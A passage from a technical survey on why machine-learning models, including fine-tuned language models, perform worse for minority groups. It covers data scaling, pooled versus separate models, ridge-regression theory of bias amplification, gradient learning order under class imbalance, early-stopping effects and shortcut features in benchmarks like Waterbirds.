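Rolf and colleagues derive a similar formula for a linear model in which two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. The slopes depend on both groups' data, but each intercept depends only on its own group's. With squared error, estimating the intercept adds an error proportional to 1/*n*<sub>g</sub>, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples from the group, so nine times as many examples reduce that part of the error to one-ninth.

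Rolf and colleagues also fitted the scaling law to five real datasets, and the results varied widely. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own count, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.54, close to the square-root law. For women in the census data, the exponent was 0.018 for their own count and 0.59 for the total. Ten times as many women would shrink the term for their own count by only 4%, while ten times as many people overall would shrink the term for the total by 74%. For images of skin lesions, data from patients aged 55 and over seemed to help the model with younger patients, but data from younger patients did not seem to help with older ones. They warn that quite different parameters can fit the same data, so the exact exponents mean little. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also reports that a group's share of the data is crucial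 in some cases and irrelevant in others.

Extra examples can hurt, although the scaling law assumes they never do. Of the 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study and showed only benign lesions. On images from the other studies, leaving that study out of training raised the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one from 0.890 to 0.905.

Giving the model group membership as an input can also backfire. In the previous section, this information let a classifier use the right threshold for each group. But Rolf and colleagues found that losses for very small groups could rise more steeply when the inputs included group membership, which they attribute to having few examples for estimating the group-specific parameters.

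In the worst case, nothing transfers from the majority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, consider tests in which half the cases come from each group. They assume only that the probability of a label changes gradually with the input. If the groups' inputs hardly overlap, then for any learning method there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

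1 / *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup>

where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of minority examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many minority examples, and no number of majority examples will do it. The same bound applies when the minority is a rare label, even if the inputs overlap. The proof gives a tiny constant (1/600), so the useful part is the rate and not the size of the error. A method can beat the bound if it exploits some further structure that the groups have in common, and pretraining may sometimes provide that.

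### When pooling helps and when it shifts errors

Positive transfer means that training on one group improves predictions for another. Chen and colleagues saw signs of it in preliminary tests, in which separate classifiers for the two groups had higher error rates for both than a single classifier. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, worked out when to expect it. In their model, each group has its own linear rule, and one linear classifier makes predictions for both. Their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched its results.

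When the minority made up 10% of the data, pooling helped it as long as the two rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small for the number of features. Pooling also helped the majority at intermediate dataset sizes, but not with plenty of data, when the majority had enough examples of its own. With very little data, the classifier overfitted to accidental details of the training examples, and accuracy dropped more for the minority.

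Even when both groups had exactly the same rule, a gap could remain if the label was correlated with group membership. The gap was larger when data were scarce. Yet even a minority of 10% could have higher accuracy than the majority if its inputs varied much less, because a compact group needs fewer examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues therefore warn that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy.

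If the best rules differ, estimation error can also shift mistakes from one group to the other. Fallah and colleagues show that it may barely change the overall loss while making predictions worse for one group and better for the other. The threshold example from the previous section illustrates this. The best shared threshold was 0.08, but a finite sample might put it 0.1 too low or too high:

| Estimated threshold | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
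|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 15.9% | 26.5% | 16.9% |
| 0.08 | 15.9% | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.18 | 16.3% | 23.1% | 16.9% |

Either mistake changes overall accuracy by only 0.1 points but changes the minority group's error by about 1.7 points. Two training runs on different samples could therefore have nearly the same accuracy but noticeably different error gaps. Comparing one fine-tuned model with its zero-shot version would show only one of these outcomes.

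### Why a pooled model can amplify a gap between equal groups

Pooling can narrow gaps through positive transfer, but it can also widen them, as it sometimes did in Bell and Sagun's image classifiers even though the groups were equal in size. Subramonian and colleagues explain how this can happen in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. They measure amplification with the ratio from the first section, which compares the pooled model's gap with the gap under separate models.

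Their model is ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. To imitate a neural network of adjustable size, they first pass the features through a layer of random weights that training never changes. The two groups can differ in how much their features vary, in how noisy their labels are and in the true weights that link features to outcomes. If *d* is the number of features, *m* the number of trainable parameters and *n* the number of examples, two ratios largely determine the model's behaviour:

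φ = *d* / *n*  
ψ = *m* / *n*

When ψ is above 1, the model is overparameterized, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. If the groups are the same size, each separate model has half the examples, so both of its ratios are twice as large.

The full formulas are long, but a small case without the random layer shows why equal groups can end up with unequal errors. Suppose there are 50 features and 5,000 examples from each group, with a label-noise variance of 1. As in one of Subramonian and colleagues' own settings, the features have a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. A group's prediction error is then its feature variance multiplied by the squared distance between the learned weights and the group's true weights:

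*R*<sub>g</sub> = variance<sub>g</sub> · ‖*w*<sub>learned</sub> − *w*<sub>g</sub>‖²

| | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| One model, same true weights | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| One model, true weights a distance of 1 apart | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Group 1's features vary more, which makes its weights easier to estimate but also makes any mistake in them add more error. With separate models, these effects cancel out and the two groups have equal error. A pooled model gives both groups the same weights, so if their true weights are also the same, group 1 has twice group 2's error. Both groups have lower error than with separate models, but the gap grows from zero, so the amplification ratio is infinite. A high ratio therefore does not show that pooling harmed either group.

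In the last row, pooling does harm both groups, and it harms group 2 more. The pooled weights are a compromise twice as close to group 1's true weights as to group 2's, because group 1's larger inputs produce larger squared errors. More data would not fix this. It is the shared-rule problem from the previous section, except that the favoured group has more variable features instead of more members.

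Model size affects the amplification ratio because the error of these models peaks when they have just enough parameters to fit the training data. Such a model can fit noisy labels only by giving some features extreme weights. With 200 examples from each group and enough features, the separate models reach this point at 200 parameters and the pooled model at 400. The ratio therefore dips near 200 parameters, where the separate models' error peaks, and jumps near 400, where the pooled model's error peaks. Part of what looks like amplification at a given size comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of data.

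Subramonian and colleagues also examined a case away from these peaks, with 0.75 features per example. Models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced the gap, and overparameterized models generally amplified it. A weaker penalty made both effects stronger, while a strong penalty kept the ratio close to 1. When features outnumbered examples, very large models also amplified the gap.

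Pooling data can narrow a gap when one group's labels are noisier. To test this on a neural network, Subramonian and colleagues used Colored MNIST, handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Training a separate network for each colour left a large gap, because the green network learned from much worse labels. A single network trained on both colours had a much smaller gap, since what it learned from red digits also applied to green ones. The ridge theory had predicted this result. But the experiment was well suited to pooling, because colour had no bearing on the right answer.

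In another simulation, the majority group supplied 90% of the examples. Both groups had the same true weights, but half the features varied only in the minority, so the majority's data contained no information about how to weigh those features. This corresponds to the first term of Rolf and colleagues' scaling law. The model size at which the minority's error peaked depended on the number of features per example. In some settings, the minority's error stayed above the majority's however large the model became.

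### More parameters did not hurt the minority in another analysis

Large models' tendency to amplify gaps seems to conflict with the result of Maity and colleagues in the previous section, where extra parameters did not hurt the minority. In their regression model, two parts of the minority's error fell or held steady as the model grew: the part from noisy labels and the part from using a single model for groups with different true weights.

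Both results can hold because the two analyses make different comparisons. Maity and colleagues compare the minority's own error in a large pooled model and a smaller pooled one, while Subramonian and colleagues compare the error gap in a pooled model with the gap between separate models. Subramonian and colleagues also find that, when features outnumber examples, the pooled model's gap shrinks as parameters are added beyond the peak but remains larger than the gap between separate models.

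The two models also make different assumptions. Maity and colleagues give both groups identically distributed inputs and equally noisy labels, which excludes the unequal feature variances in the table above and the minority-only features in the last simulation. Their random layer is also nonlinear, while Subramonian and colleagues' is linear. This difference matters because Maity and colleagues found the opposite result for an ordinary linear model with little noise.

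Their result does not fully extend to classification either. In a simulated classification version of the model, more parameters helped the minority when the groups' true weights pointed less than 90 degrees apart, but increased its error when the weights pointed in broadly opposite directions. This version is closer to fine-tuned classifiers than the regression model is, because it also assigns labels, but Maity and colleagues present only the simulation and leave the theoretical analysis as an open problem. Shortcut features, covered in a later section, can also make larger models worse for the minority.

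### From ridge regression to fine-tuned networks

The theory fits best when fine-tuning trains only a new output layer on a frozen representation, as with the toxicity classifier built on PaLM 2 S. The output layer is then a linear model whose features come from the representation. With 1,000 features per input and 400 training examples, φ is 2.5. This ratio probably overstates the difficulty, because features from a pretrained network tend to overlap in what they measure.

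Such a classifier usually minimises logistic loss, not squared error. Fallah and colleagues extended their analysis to logistic regression and found the same kinds of effect. Noisy outcomes and differences between the groups' true weights both add error. Part of the estimation error also moves from one group to the other without changing the overall objective. These results support the general mechanism, but not the exact model sizes at which ridge regression amplifies a gap.

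The match is weaker when fine-tuning also changes the representation, as in full fine-tuning or LoRA. The features change during training, and the parameters start from useful pretrained values, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how freely the model can fit noise. Subramonian and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a random first layer often cannot learn even one standard nonlinear neuron, and that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks.

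Experiments on neural networks only partly agree with the theory. Subramonian and colleagues predict that amplification in overparameterized models grows during training and then levels off. But Bell and Sagun found that the amplification ratio peaked at about 1.2 early in the training of ResNet-18 and then fell to slightly above 1. Widening the network also brought the ratio close to 1.

Amplification can vary between groups within a single network. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs, with equal numbers of images and the same mix of ages for each racial label. Accuracy was lowest on images labelled Black. Compared with training separate models for each group, training one network widened almost all the gaps between these images and other groups, but narrowed the gaps between images labelled white and other groups.

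In their closest experiment to fine-tuning, they trained one new layer on features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. The training data were photographs of household objects, with equal numbers from four income groups. A single classifier trained on all four groups left the poorest households further behind than separate classifiers for each group did. However, the types of object differed between income groups, and pretraining may also have affected the comparison.

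Developers can test whether scarce data is the problem without relying on ridge regression, by fine-tuning on a quarter, half and all of the examples, keeping the group shares fixed, and plotting each group's error, much as Chen and colleagues did with simpler classifiers. If the minority's error is still falling after the majority's has levelled off, more data will probably narrow the gap. If both have levelled off, the remaining gap is more likely to come from noise or bias. Chen and colleagues caution that the final error level is hard to estimate from the amounts of data usually available, and a small minority test set would make it harder still.

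## Why gradient training learns the majority first

The gap between groups can also depend on how long training lasts. Even when a model could eventually classify both groups well, training often lowers the majority's loss first. If training stops early, the gap may be wide, though further training would narrow it.

### How one training step affects each group

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. That direction comes from the sum of two gradients, *G*<sub>maj</sub> and *G*<sub>min</sub>, each already multiplied by its group's share of the data. For a small step of size η, the minority's part of the loss changes by about

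−η · |*G*<sub>min</sub>|² · (1 + *C* · cos α)

Here *C* is the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and α is the angle between them. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derive the resulting condition for two classes: a class's loss is sure to fall only if 1 + *C* · cos α is positive. If the two groups' average gradients are equally long before weighting, *C* is simply the ratio of their sizes:

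| Majority to minority | *C* | Minority's loss falls if the angle is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 180° |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 96° |
| 60 to 1 | 60 | 91° |

When the groups are the same size, almost any gradient step helps both, but with a large imbalance, a step helps the minority only if the two groups' gradients point in broadly similar directions. The minority then benefits from the majority's examples too. At a ratio of 9 to 1, if the gradients are 60° apart, the minority's loss falls 5.5 times as fast as it would with its own gradient alone, but if they are 120° apart, its loss rises.

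As the model fits the majority's examples, their gradients shrink and *C* falls. The minority's gradient then has more influence, even though its share of the data has not changed. Francazi and colleagues stress that the deciding factor is the ratio of gradients, which depends on how hard each class is as well as how many examples it has.

### Rare labels make a conflict likely

When the minority is a rare label, the gradients tend to conflict from the start, because the quickest way to lower the average loss is to predict the common label more often for every input. Suppose 10% of cases are positive and the model starts by giving everyone a 50% chance of being positive:

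| Prediction for every case | Loss on the common label | Loss on the rare label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of positive | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% chance of positive | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The average loss halves while the loss on the rare label more than triples. In this phase, the model has learned how common each label is but nothing about which cases are positive. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives an exact solution for this phase in a linear network, where early predictions are heavily biased toward the majority class.

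Francazi and colleagues call the resulting fall in accuracy the "minority initial drop". They trained a neural network on two classes with an imbalance of 60 to 1. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), it labelled the whole majority class correctly and none of the minority class. When they rescaled the two classes' gradients to equal length at every step, the drop disappeared. On a test set with classes of equal size, this version performed better after about 200 epochs than ordinary gradient descent did at any point in 3,500. Only the gradients' lengths had changed, which is good evidence that the difference in length caused the delay.

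Those runs computed each step from the whole dataset. Training usually uses small random batches, which adds a second problem. A batch contains few minority examples, so their average gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that would reduce the class's loss. With batches of 32 examples, a group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from about 72% of batches. Francazi and colleagues found that rescaling the gradients no longer prevented the drop with random batches, but putting equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch did.

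Accuracy on the minority class often drops at first during training, but not always. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 imbalanced tabular datasets with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Majority-class accuracy reached at least 99% within three epochs on every dataset, while minority-class accuracy usually fell to zero before recovering. However, on one dataset with an imbalance of 110 to 1, the network learned both classes at the same rate because they were easy to tell apart. On another with a similar imbalance but about 1,290 minority examples, the network learned the minority class slowly, but accuracy on that class did not first fall to zero. Minority-class accuracy did drop on a dataset with a milder imbalance of 36 to 1, probably because it had only seven minority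 examples.

A minority group of people faces the same conflict if its mix of labels differs from the majority's. In the grading data of Wang and colleagues, for example, pupils still learning English rarely earn the top score. If both groups have the same mix, learning how common each label is helps them equally.

### The favoured group can change during training

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, studied groups that each contain both labels. Their model is a linear classifier that sees every example once. The two groups can differ in size, in how much their inputs vary, in their mix of labels and in the rule that determines the label. The equations for training have an exact solution when the number of features is very large, and the group with the lower loss can change twice:

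- At first, the classifier does better on the group with more examples and a more lopsided mix of labels, because it can guess many of that group's labels from the group's typical input.
- It then improves faster on the group whose inputs vary more, since larger inputs produce larger gradients.
- In the end, with a small step size, it does better on the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation.

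In one example, the larger group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the smaller group has a variance of 0.5. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its standard deviation gives 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller. The larger group therefore ends up with the lower error, but the smaller group has the lower error for part of the training. An audit of a model saved during that period would find a gap in the minority's favour.

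If both groups are centred on the same point and have similar rules, their shares of the data barely affect which one the classifier learns faster at first. The formula for a single step suggests this is because the two groups' gradients point in similar directions, so a step that mostly reflects the majority's examples also helps the minority.

Jain and colleagues saw the same reversals in small neural networks. In one test, a network had to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group made up 10% of the images, but its pixel values were five times as large. The network did better on this group at first and on the other group later. In a test with photographs, changing each group's share of the data made almost no difference until near the end of training.

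Gradient training tends to learn the majority first. This tendency is strongest when the minority is a rare label, and weaker when the groups have similar rules linking inputs to labels and similar mixes of labels.

### How close the majority's best model is to the best model for everyone

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, ask how training gets from a model that suits only the majority to one that takes account of both groups. They split the average loss into two parts:

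*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>1</sub>(θ) + *L*<sub>0</sub>(θ)

θ stands for all the model's parameters, *L*<sub>1</sub> is the majority's contribution and *L*<sub>0</sub> the minority's, each already weighted by the group's share. A "stereotypical predictor" is a model at which the gradient of *L*<sub>1</sub> is zero. Training on the majority alone could end there. A full-data predictor is the equivalent for the whole loss *L*.

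If the minority's part is small enough, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one full-data predictor close to it, and

distance between them ≤ 4τ / δ

τ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of the minority's part, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's part near its flat points. At the stereotypical predictor, the majority's gradient is zero, so only the minority's gradient, at most τ long, moves the parameters. The majority's gradient then grows by roughly δ or more for each unit of distance and soon cancels it. In linear regression, the gap between the two predictors shrinks when the minority has fewer examples or when its inputs vary less.

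Bachoc and colleagues also define a region in which a step that lowers the total loss does not lower the majority's part, and so cannot raise the minority's part. They prove that this region lies within 2τ / δ of the stereotypical predictors, except near the edge of the parameter range they consider. Almost everywhere else, training improves the model for the majority, though the same step can also improve it for the minority.

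The theory assumes that the majority's loss curves in every direction near its flat points. In a large network, the parameters can usually move in many directions with almost no effect on the training loss. δ is then close to zero, so the bound gives little information unless the minority is extremely small.

Closeness in parameters is also a poor guide to closeness in predictions. In one experiment on distinguishing cars from trucks, cars made up about 3% of the images. The stereotypical and full-data predictors differed by only 0.6% of the length of the parameter vector, yet training took an average of 469 epochs to get from one to the other.

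### A lower bound on the time to catch up

For the catch-up time, Bachoc and colleagues consider an unlucky training path that passes exactly through a stereotypical predictor. If Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss, the time needed to reduce the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its size is at least

(1 / Λ) · log(1 / ε)

Their simplest example has one parameter, *x*. The majority's loss is *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0. The minority's is δ(*x* − *c*)²/2, which is lowest at *c*, and δ is now the minority's small weight. The total is lowest at δ*c* / (1 + δ), just beyond 0. Training starts at −2*c* with a step size of 0.01. The first column of step counts below is theirs, and the others follow from their formulas:

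| Minority weight δ | Steps to reach the majority's best value | Further steps to cover 90% of the remaining distance | Minority loss per example: start, majority's best, overall best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 525 | 227 | 4.5, 0.5, 0.490 |
| 0.001 | 759 | 229 | 4.5, 0.5, 0.499 |
| 0.0001 | 990 | 229 | 4.5, 0.5, 0.4999 |

Losses are in units of *c*². A smaller minority makes the first phase longer, mostly because gradient descent slows down as it approaches its target, and the majority's best value is closer to that target when the minority is smaller. The second phase is about equally long for all three weights. The general bound on catch-up time does not include the group shares, so it cannot explain why the delay grows with imbalance.

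The last column matters more for the minority. The minority's loss falls by 89% while the model approaches the majority's best value, and by at most another 2% during the catch-up phase. Training longer achieves almost nothing because of the shared-rule problem. It can help only if the model is flexible enough to suit both groups, as a large neural network often is.

### How much extra training the experiments needed

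Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in real networks. They took the extra training time the minority needed to reach an accuracy target and divided it by the time overall accuracy took to reach the same target. With a delay of 450%, a model that reaches the target overall at epoch 20 reaches it for the minority at epoch 110.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and removed most of the images from one class. These are the delays for a target of 90%, averaged over three runs:

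| Network | Parameters | 50 images left (1%) | 500 images left (10%) | 1,500 images left (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 152% | 112% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% |

There was no delay with 4,000 images left, so the class was not simply harder than the others. At the "1%" level, the class made up about 0.1% of all the images, and ResNet-18 recognised almost none of the class's images for roughly the first 60 epochs. Larger networks generally had shorter delays, but design also affected the delay, as the results for VGG19 and ResNet-50 show.

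The size of the delay depends on the accuracy target. When Bachoc and colleagues raised the target from 90% to 99%, the delays at the most extreme imbalance fell to between 34% and 70%, presumably because accuracy on the majority also rises slowly over the last few points. When they changed the optimiser to AdamW, a variant of Adam, the delays still ranged from 220% to 465% at the same imbalance and the 90% target.

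Two other datasets gave very different results. On the Adult income data, the delay was 416% for high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training set. On EuroSAT satellite images, it was 45% for bluish pictures, also about 3% of the data.

These experiments differ in several ways from fine-tuning a language model on data about different groups of people. The networks started from random parameters rather than a pretrained model. The delays were measured using accuracy on the training data, which a model can raise by memorising examples. The CIFAR-10 minority is a label, and the Adult minority is defined partly by its label, since every woman in it earns over $50,000. A model that initially predicts a low income for nearly everyone would also misclassify high-earning men, but they count as part of the majority.

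The Adult data also show that catching up in training may not help with new cases. Bachoc and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one after another, and recorded its accuracy as the number of trees grew. For high-earning women, training accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, but test accuracy rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there. For image networks, they report that the minority caught up on the test data too.

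### What this means for a few epochs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, and developers commonly stop when the average loss on validation data no longer falls. This average weights groups by their share of the data, just as the training loss does. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the validation data. If its loss rises by 0.003 in an epoch and the minority's falls by 0.02, the average rises by 0.0007. The developer would stop while the model was still improving for the minority.

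*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020) found that BERT learned minority examples later. The study fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The minority examples were pairs that share most of their words even though the first sentence does not imply the second. Average validation accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5, but accuracy on the minority rose until around epoch 10. The minority's training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

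Longer fine-tuning also improved accuracy on a separate test of pairs with many words in common. Earlier work with BERT had reported 53.8% on this test, where guessing gives about 50%. With up to 20 epochs, Tu and colleagues reached 62.5%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs was almost the same (84.5%, compared with 84.0%). Average validation loss rose during the extra epochs even though average accuracy held steady, so a developer who stops training when the loss rises would stop especially early.

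This is the most direct evidence that the length of fine-tuning affects a minority's accuracy, but the groups are sentence patterns, not people. The delay lasted far fewer epochs than in most of the image experiments. That could be because BERT starts with a useful representation, or because MultiNLI has 393,000 training pairs, so each epoch contains thousands of steps.

*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) also reports that using average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training leads to poor worst-group accuracy. If the validation data include group membership, a developer can use worst-group accuracy instead. Otherwise, the paper recommends stopping when accuracy differs least between labels. This label-based method will probably work best when the neglected group is closely tied to a rare label.

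A developer who stops training when the average validation loss is lowest can also stop too late. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on data in which a few examples had random answers that the models could only memorise. Trained on these examples alone, a model reached its lowest validation loss after one epoch. When these examples made up 1% of a larger dataset, the majority kept the average loss falling for several more epochs, and the model memorised the rare answers far more strongly. The experiment measured memorisation, not classification errors, but the same stopping rule could let a classifier overfit a small, hard group.

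### Does longer training close the gap?

Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks for imbalanced data, but warn that very large models may learn misleading correlations. Other evidence shows that longer training can make a model less fair. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025) followed the language model Pythia-6.9b through pretraining. On a test of identifying a person's gender, the difference in performance between "male" and "female" grew as training went on. By the paper's measure, stopping early would have made the model 92.5% fairer. Subramonian and colleagues also find in their ridge-regression theory that stopping early can reduce amplification.

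The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on the minority, whereas the Pythia study measured a difference between groups. More training can improve the minority's accuracy and still widen the gap, as in result B of the invented test.

The benefit of extra epochs also depends on whether the minority's examples contain a pattern that the model can still learn. With BERT, they did, and extra epochs improved accuracy on new examples. In most of the datasets that Mustapha and colleagues used, networks eventually classified every training example correctly but remained much worse on new minority cases than on new majority ones. More epochs cannot supply information that is missing from a handful of examples. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found a similar limit in BERT. During fine-tuning, the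 model's performance stayed at its best for a long period before it began to memorise noisy labels, so the exact stopping point mattered little. But with extremely few examples of a class, it never predicted that class at test time.

A developer can tell these cases apart by saving the model after each epoch and measuring each group's error on training and held-out data. If the minority's held-out error is still falling, stopping would be premature. If only its training error is falling, the model is probably memorising. The held-out data needs to include enough minority examples, because when many saved models are compared on a small sample, the best one may have scored well by chance.

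The order in which a model learns groups could explain some of the gaps in fine-tuned language models better than others. It fits Das and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where LoRA with a low rank left the largest gap between a common and a rare label. With so few trainable parameters, the model may have been slow to stop favouring the common label. Learning order is a poor explanation for the gaps in Atwood and colleagues' toxicity classifier, which is a logistic regression on a fixed representation. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and if they trained it to convergence, the order in which it learned the groups would not affect the result.

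The explanation is possible for the housing model but hard to test on the existing data. If women's true positive rates kept rising after overall accuracy had levelled off, longer fine-tuning would narrow the gap. But the test set probably includes too few women to show such a trend reliably.

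## How shortcut features fail the minority in large models

Extra training helps a minority only if the model learns something that carries over to new cases. Often the model can more easily learn a shortcut feature, which predicts the label for most training examples but not for the minority. A classifier that relies on this feature can be accurate on average and still fail wherever it predicts the wrong label.

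### Waterbirds and similar benchmarks

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced the dataset, which was made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 73% show landbirds on land and 22% show waterbirds on water. Only 4% show landbirds on water, and 1% (56 images) show waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background can therefore label 95% of the training images correctly.

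Three other datasets have the same structure. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the composition of all four:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut feature | Rarest combination | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Blond or not | Gender | Blond men | 0.9% |
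| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity, such as a religion | Toxic comments that mention none | 4.7% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation word in the second sentence | Second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first | 0.7% |

Only CelebA and CivilComments involve groups of people, and even their groups don't closely match demographic minorities. Men make up 42% of the CelebA images, and CivilComments groups comments by whom they mention.

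The shortcut is also much weaker in CivilComments. About 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Harmless comments that mention an identity are common, making up a third of the training data. But the difference in toxicity rates still matters in borderline cases. If the wording of a comment that mentions no identity suggests a 35% chance of toxicity, equally strong evidence implies a 55% chance for a comment that does mention one.

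### Why average loss rewards the shortcut

Suppose a bird's appearance gives the right label 90% of the time on either background. With the group shares in Waterbirds, three decision rules would have these accuracies:

| Decision rule | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
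| Background only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Best combination | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 96.2% |

The best combination uses appearance to classify birds on water but calls every bird on land a landbird. On land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, so even a bird that looks like a waterbird is about seven times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird. More data of the same kind would not change this. Using appearance on land would improve overall accuracy only if appearance were right more than 98.4% of the time. Training created a similar incentive for the word-based classifier that missed female surgeons, because "surgeon" was a rare label among women.

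*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a shortcut can lower the loss on test data similar to the training data. Trained networks show a milder version of the pattern in the table. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.3% for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land.

### Fitting the exceptions without learning from them

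A large network can rely on the background and still classify every training image correctly by memorising the exceptions. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, using the average loss:

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
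| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

The failure on the worst group was invisible in the training data.

An overparameterized model can fit every training example with many different parameter settings. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that training tends to find a setting that requires little memorising. The model can use the shortcut and memorise the minority examples, or it can use the features that determine the label and memorise every example in which those features are too noisy. If the minority is small and those features are noisy, using the shortcut requires less memorising.

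Their simulation allows a rough count of these exceptions. It has 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example has 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of the shortcut attribute. Averaging the label measurements gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, so a model that uses only those measurements has about 476 exceptions to memorise, while a model that uses only the shortcut has 300. If the majority were only half the data, the shortcut would leave 1,500 exceptions and lose its advantage.

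In the simulations, increasing model size raised the worst group's error only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was also informative enough relative to the real features. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced or when pure noise replaced the shortcut measurements.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the argument for a linear model with many extra noise features that it can use to memorise examples. The squared length of the weights the model needs grows with the number of minority examples if it uses only the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses only the real feature. Training favours short weights, so it favours the shortcut. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, but it assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and that the shortcut has almost no noise. It therefore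 shows that the mechanism can occur but doesn't establish how often it does.

The experiments on model size need careful reading, because most of them did not use the average loss. They reweighted the training examples so that each group counted equally. These are the test errors on the worst group:

| Data | Best smaller model, reweighted | Overparameterized model, reweighted | Average loss, any size |
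|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% | Over 48% |

Reweighting makes errors on the minority add more to the loss, so a small model that cannot memorise the minority examples has to use the real features. A large model can memorise them, so the extra weight achieves little. With the average loss, accuracy on the worst group was poor at every model size, while average accuracy improved. Memorisation therefore explains why reweighting fails in large models better than it explains why ordinary training fails the minority.

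Memorising the exceptions does not seem to harm accuracy on the rare groups. In the 2019 experiments, image networks trained on the average loss did even worse on these groups when training stopped after a few epochs, before they had memorised the exceptions. Worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% after full training. For BERT on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy hardly differed. The image networks had apparently learned the shortcut first, then learned something from fitting the exceptions that also applied to new images.

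Even when large models learn the exceptions, their predictions on them may be fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of fully trained models. The disturbance changed predictions far more often for the exceptions than for examples that fit the shortcut. One would expect this if the models handle most examples with a shared rule and the exceptions one by one.

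### How class balancing can backfire in fine-tuning

Developers often lack group labels but always have class labels, so a common precaution is to balance the classes. LaBonte and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size.
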